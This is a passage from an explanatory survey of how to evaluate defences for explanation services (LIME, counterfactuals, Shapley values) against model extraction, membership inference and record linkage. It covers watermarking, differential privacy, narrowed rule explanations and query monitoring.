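Magara and colleagues ran this comparison for a service that returns LIME's feature weights but withholds its bin edges. For a logistic regression on the crop data, the AUTOLYCUS attack reached 80.4% agreement with full explanations, 39.5% with the edges withheld and 38.9% with no explanations. The formula gives the defence a near-perfect score of 99%, but their CUTPURSE attack, which calculates its own bin edges, reached 91.6% agreement on the same model without requesting any explanations.

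The defence therefore stopped one attack and left the model as easy to copy as before. Against the defended service, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by an average of 16.3 points on the four datasets with continuous features. On the mushroom data, whose features are all categories, withholding the edges even raised AUTOLYCUS's score against the logistic regression from 83.6% to 92.3%.

A fair test lets the attacker respond to the defence. She can ignore the explanations, so lowering her score below what she gets from predictions alone doesn't count as extra protection. She can also derive her own explanations from the predictions. If the service adds fresh noise to every answer, she can ask the same question 25 times and average the answers, which cuts the noise to a fifth. The service can prevent that by storing its first answer and reusing it, but she can change one value by a penny and ask again.

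The evaluator also measures whether the defence makes the counterfactuals less useful to applicants. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that actually get the other decision. Distance is how much the applicant has to change. Actionability is whether a person can make the change at all, which excludes changes such as becoming younger.

An evaluation has to report both validity and distance, because a service can improve one by worsening the other. In the loan model, the refused applicant with income 0.25 and savings 0.5 is told to raise her income to 0.5, which puts her exactly on the boundary. If the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both features, half of these counterfactuals land on the refused side. The bank can restore validity to about 95% by aiming for a score of 0.78 instead of 0.70, but the applicant then has to raise her income by 0.35 instead of 0.25.

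### Differentially private counterfactuals

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a neural network to generate counterfactuals and added noise during its training. The noise limits how much any one training record can influence the generator, but not what the counterfactuals reveal about the decision boundary, so only experiments can show whether it protects the model against copying.

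The attacker sends random inputs and trains a substitute to match the target's probabilities as well as its labels, a technique called knowledge distillation. The experiments use data on credit applications, card fraud and California house prices. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the query budgets, and two measures of the counterfactuals' quality. Prediction gain is the average rise in the model's probability for the desired class.

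| Dataset | Agreement without counterfactuals (%) | Agreement with private counterfactuals (%) | Prediction gain, ordinary → private | Distance, ordinary → private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applications | 57–79 | 60–83 | 0.243 → 0.121 | 24.6 → 17.0 |
| Card fraud | 60–81 | 63–82 | 0.700 → 0.445 | 35.3 → 10.5 |
| House prices | 59–75 | 59–68 | 0.633 → 0.678 | 3.9 → 1.0 |

On the credit data with 50 queries, ordinary counterfactuals gave about 83% agreement. Private ones gave about 60%, close to the 57% reached without counterfactuals, so the defence removed nearly 90% of the gain. On the house-price data, the attacker reached 68% with private counterfactuals and 75% without any. She could have ignored the private counterfactuals, so the 68% overstates the protection.

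The agreement figures need careful interpretation because only 492 of the 284,807 card transactions are fraudulent. If the evaluation data kept that proportion, a substitute that never predicted fraud would probably agree with the target model more often than any attack in the study.

Ezzeddine and colleagues call the distance measure "actionability" and define lower values as better, yet they interpret the fall in distance as a loss for the user. One possible reason is that the generator probably moved the inputs very little on the credit and housing data, where the private counterfactuals looked about as unrealistic as the random inputs they came from. On house prices, though, the smaller change produced a slightly larger prediction gain, which is better advice on both measures. All of these figures describe counterfactuals for random inputs, so measuring what applicants lose requires real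 records.

In a second study, *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of noise added to the generator's training, the classifier's training, or both. On the housing data, the substitute model's agreement with the target rose from 70% with 50 queries to 80% with 1,000 when the attacker used ordinary counterfactuals. With the most noise in the generator's training, it rose from 50% to 72%.

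The same noise cut the average prediction gain from 0.488 to 0.055. An average ordinary counterfactual would raise a 30% probability of the desired class to about 79%, but an average private one would raise it to only about 36%, which leaves the decision unchanged. The defence therefore worked mostly because the explanations it returned were no longer counterfactuals. The study did not test an attack without counterfactuals, so nobody can calculate how much of the attacker's gain from counterfactuals the noise removed.

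It is also unknown how such counterfactuals would affect attacks that recover a model exactly. Khouna and colleagues leave this question open for their attack on trees. Their proof assumes that the service returns the closest counterfactual.

### Watermarked counterfactuals

A watermark lets the owner of a model recognise a copy afterwards. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (Guo, Choudhury and colleagues, 2024) adds a small shift to each counterfactual. Its method, CFMark, chooses the shifts by simulating a thief who trains a copy on the shifted points. It looks for shifts that make the copy more confident about the shifted points than about the originals, while keeping the owner's model almost equally confident about both.

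To check a suspected copy, the owner submits the original and shifted versions of many counterfactuals to it and uses a t-test to compare the average probabilities it returns for each. If the average for the shifted versions is higher by more than a set margin, the owner concludes that the suspect was trained on them.

To evaluate a watermark, the evaluator needs the share of copies the test detects and the share of other models it wrongly flags. The attack's agreement is the wrong score because a watermark isn't meant to lower it. Guo and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four datasets with three counterfactual generators. Two thirds learned from watermarked counterfactuals, and the rest learned from labels alone.

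They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accused models that are guilty) and recall (the share of guilty models that the test accuses). F1 averaged 0.89. Accusing every model would give 0.80, because two thirds of them are guilty. With the generator C-CHVAE, the average was also 0.80, and F1 on the credit card data was only 0.52.

F1 can be high even when a defence accuses almost every innocent model. In one setting, CFMark without a term that penalises false alarms caught all 100 guilty models but also accused 48 of 50 innocent ones, which gives an F1 of 0.81. With the term at full strength, it still caught all the guilty models and accused none of the innocent ones.

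The watermark does little harm to applicants. Validity fell by 1.3% on average and distance rose by 1.6%, although in the worst case, C-CHVAE on home equity loans, validity fell from 100% to 94%. When the thief tried to remove the watermark by training the copy further, the test still caught nearly all copies. It caught more than 75% after the thief had deleted about 60% of the copy's weights. A thief could also try rounding the counterfactuals before training on them, which takes almost no effort.

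The test needs the suspect model's probabilities, so it cannot detect a copy that returns only labels. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that it also cannot detect a copy that the thief uses only internally, for example to prepare other attacks.

### Perturbed attributions

Oksuz and colleagues report a defence that slightly shifts the numbers in an attribution in the direction chosen to mislead an attacker most. Yan and colleagues tested it against their attack that needs no real images. The attack's accuracy changed by 0.49 points on house numbers and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. The perturbation may have left the useful structure intact, or the attributions may have contributed little to the attack. Comparing the attack's accuracy with and without the explanation loss would show which.

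*DeepLeak* (2026) reports much larger effects against membership inference. Its defences cap extreme attribution values, add noise according to how sensitive the explanation is, and hide some features. Across 15 explanation methods, Oksuz and colleagues report that these defences reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. The researchers first built a stronger attack, which exposed up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier ones. Testing only against the earlier attacks would have made the defences look better than they are. These results don't carry over to extraction or reconstruction, which use different information in the same attribution values.

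The loan model can be used to work out how much noise a service would need to add to Shapley values. Suppose an applicant's report gives −0.12 for savings, and the attacker knows that the weight on savings is 0.6 and the average savings value is 0.4. If the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, the attacker's estimate of the applicant's savings is wrong by 0.08 on average. Someone who knows only that the bank refused the applicant, and guesses the median savings of refused applicants, is wrong by 0.22 on average, so the noisy report still leaks a great deal.

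Raising the attacker's error to 0.22 takes noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16. With that much noise, a feature that contributed +0.06 appears as a negative contribution more than a third of the time, and the applicant is told that her savings hurt her when they helped. The attacker can still guess more accurately by combining the noisy report with the refusal than by using either alone.

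Allana and Dara tested adding noise to attributions as a defence against attribute inference. According to Oksuz and colleagues, they measured the attack's success together with the explanation's faithfulness and the model's accuracy. An evaluation that leaves out any of these measures can make almost any amount of noise look good.

### Explanations that reveal only part of a rule

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents Faithful Defense, which keeps explanations true but makes them narrower, whereas noise makes them less true. It works for models made of rules, where an applicant who meets every condition of any one rule is refused. If the rule is "income below $5,000", the service might explain a refusal as "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". Everyone who fits that description is refused, but an attacker can't tell from it that the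 rule also covers older people.

The service adds a limited number of extra conditions (at most three in the experiments), chosen so that the explanation covers as few past customers as possible. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, but picking one condition at a time usually took less than 0.1 seconds. If a later applicant fits an earlier explanation, the service repeats it. Without this repetition, an attacker could collect several narrowed versions of one rule and see what they have in common.

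Zhong and colleagues let the attacker send 2,000 queries about three credit datasets. The attacker chose queries in three ways: at random outside the regions already explained, with an active learning algorithm, or by moving one feature just past the edge of an explanation. The last method was usually the most effective. On two of the datasets, the defence generally caused the substitute to make more errors than it did when the service returned the full rule or added conditions at random. In some cases the attacker did about as well as with no explanations, which is the best result such a defence can achieve. The advantage was less clear on the third dataset, which contains loan applications.

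They also checked faithfulness by counting approved people whom the explanations wrongly described as refused, and found none. Rules from LIME wrongly described 19.8% of approved people as refused on one dataset and 15.7% on another.

This check doesn't detect when an explanation misleads applicants. A 20-year-old who reads that explanation may think she only has to wait a year, but the model will refuse her at 21 too. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that other reasons may exist, but that wouldn't tell her that her age was irrelevant. An evaluator can measure the problem by changing each stated condition in turn and recording how often the decision changes.

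### Blurred records against linkage

Goethals and colleagues propose making quasi-identifiers less precise. This protects something different, the identity of the past customer whose record a service returns as a counterfactual. The counterfactual is k-anonymous if at least k people match the published values.

In their example, Lisa, who is 21, receives the record of Fiona, a 24-year-old in Antwerp. The bank could blur Fiona's age to "20 to 29". A test of this defence should first count how many people in the training data match the blurred record, then check whether they differ in the private fields. If ten women match and all earn $60,000, Lisa still learns Fiona's income.

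The third check is validity. Lisa is already between 20 and 29, so the advice no longer mentions age. If the model approves only people aged 24 and over, she can follow the advice and still be refused. In that case, only six of the ten ages in the band are valid, so the evaluator should report the share of the blurred region that the model approves.

Blurring does little against extraction because the attacker still learns where the decision changes, only less precisely. Guo and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier defence that sorts features into bands.

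### What private training protects

According to Oksuz and colleagues, explanations calculated only from a model trained with differential privacy keep the privacy guarantee for the training records. The guarantee fails if the explanation service also uses the raw data, for example by returning the nearest approved customer as the counterfactual.

The guarantee doesn't cover an explained record, because the model receives it only after training. Suppose private training changes the loan model's weight for savings from 0.6 to 0.55. An applicant with savings of 0.20 now gets a Shapley value of −0.11 instead of −0.12. An attacker who sends two invented applicants finds the new weight and the average savings, and still calculates that the applicant's savings are 0.20.

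The guarantee also doesn't cover the model's behaviour. If the service returns gradients, one query reveals a private model's weights as easily as an ordinary model's. In the 2025 experiments on housing data, the highest agreement was 80% when the classifier was trained without noise and 76% when it was trained with a little. Ezzeddine and colleagues count this drop as protection, but the two figures come from attacks on different classifiers, and each would need to be compared with an attack on the same classifier that doesn't use explanations. On a second dataset, of brain recordings, the largest amount of noise lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 85% and the share of positive cases it found from 90% to 66%.

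A defence that protects one output can also leave another open to attack. MemGuard alters the model's probabilities to hide whether a record was in the training data, but attacks that use the explanations still achieved an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Query limits, monitoring and switching explanations off

Monitoring systems such as PRADA look for unusual patterns of queries. Aïvodji and colleagues explain that this works badly against their attack because the attacker can send all the inputs in one batch, and the inputs can look like ordinary customers' records. The attacker can also spread them over several accounts. The attack passed 90% agreement on Adult Income with 250 inputs, or 500 requests, so an attacker limited to ten requests per account would need 50 accounts. A useful test of a request limit therefore reports how many accounts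 an attack needs, and a useful test of monitoring reports how many attackers it catches at a stated rate of false alarms among real customers.

Query limits help even less when a single counterfactual is enough to reveal a linear model. They also don't help with a stolen report, for which Oksuz and colleagues recommend access controls, encryption, short retention and logs of who opened it.

Switching explanations off protects the explained record to some extent, because there is no report to steal. It protects the model less, because an attacker can derive explanations from the predictions or, as CUTPURSE does, copy the model without them. Magara and colleagues tested CUTPURSE only on small tabular models, assuming the attacker had some suitable data. When a service returns raw gradients for images, switching them off forces the attacker to send many more queries.

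### Defences and the duty to explain

The law may prevent a lender from switching explanations off. Zhong and colleagues cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which applicants can demand the specific reasons for a refusal even if the lender uses a complicated algorithm. They argue that an explanation must therefore describe the model's actual reasoning. On that reading, a lender that adds enough noise to hide a feature's true effect no longer complies.

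Applicants benefit most from varied counterfactuals close to their current situation, but these also help attackers. Aïvodji and colleagues expect extraction to improve as explanations become more realistic, and conclude that services will often have to balance useful explanations against the risk of extraction. A bank could give an applicant it has identified one close counterfactual about her own application, and refuse to explain invented applications. She would keep most of the benefit but could no longer compare options, and the bank should count that as a drawback.

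Some people copy models for legitimate reasons. A company can publish explanations that make an unfair model look fair, which Aïvodji and colleagues call fairwashing. An outside auditor who relies on those explanations may miss the unfairness, but she can build a substitute model and test it on as many invented applicants as she likes. An applicant with a copy can also try out changes to her income or debts without revealing them to the lender.

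Baltz and colleagues found that substitutes with similar agreement can differ in how they treat groups, so an auditor should confirm any unfairness she finds in a substitute with a few queries to the real model. A defence that prevents theft by corrupting every explanation also prevents this kind of audit. A company that adopts one should therefore offer auditors another form of access, and an evaluator should test whether that access lets them detect a bias planted in the model.
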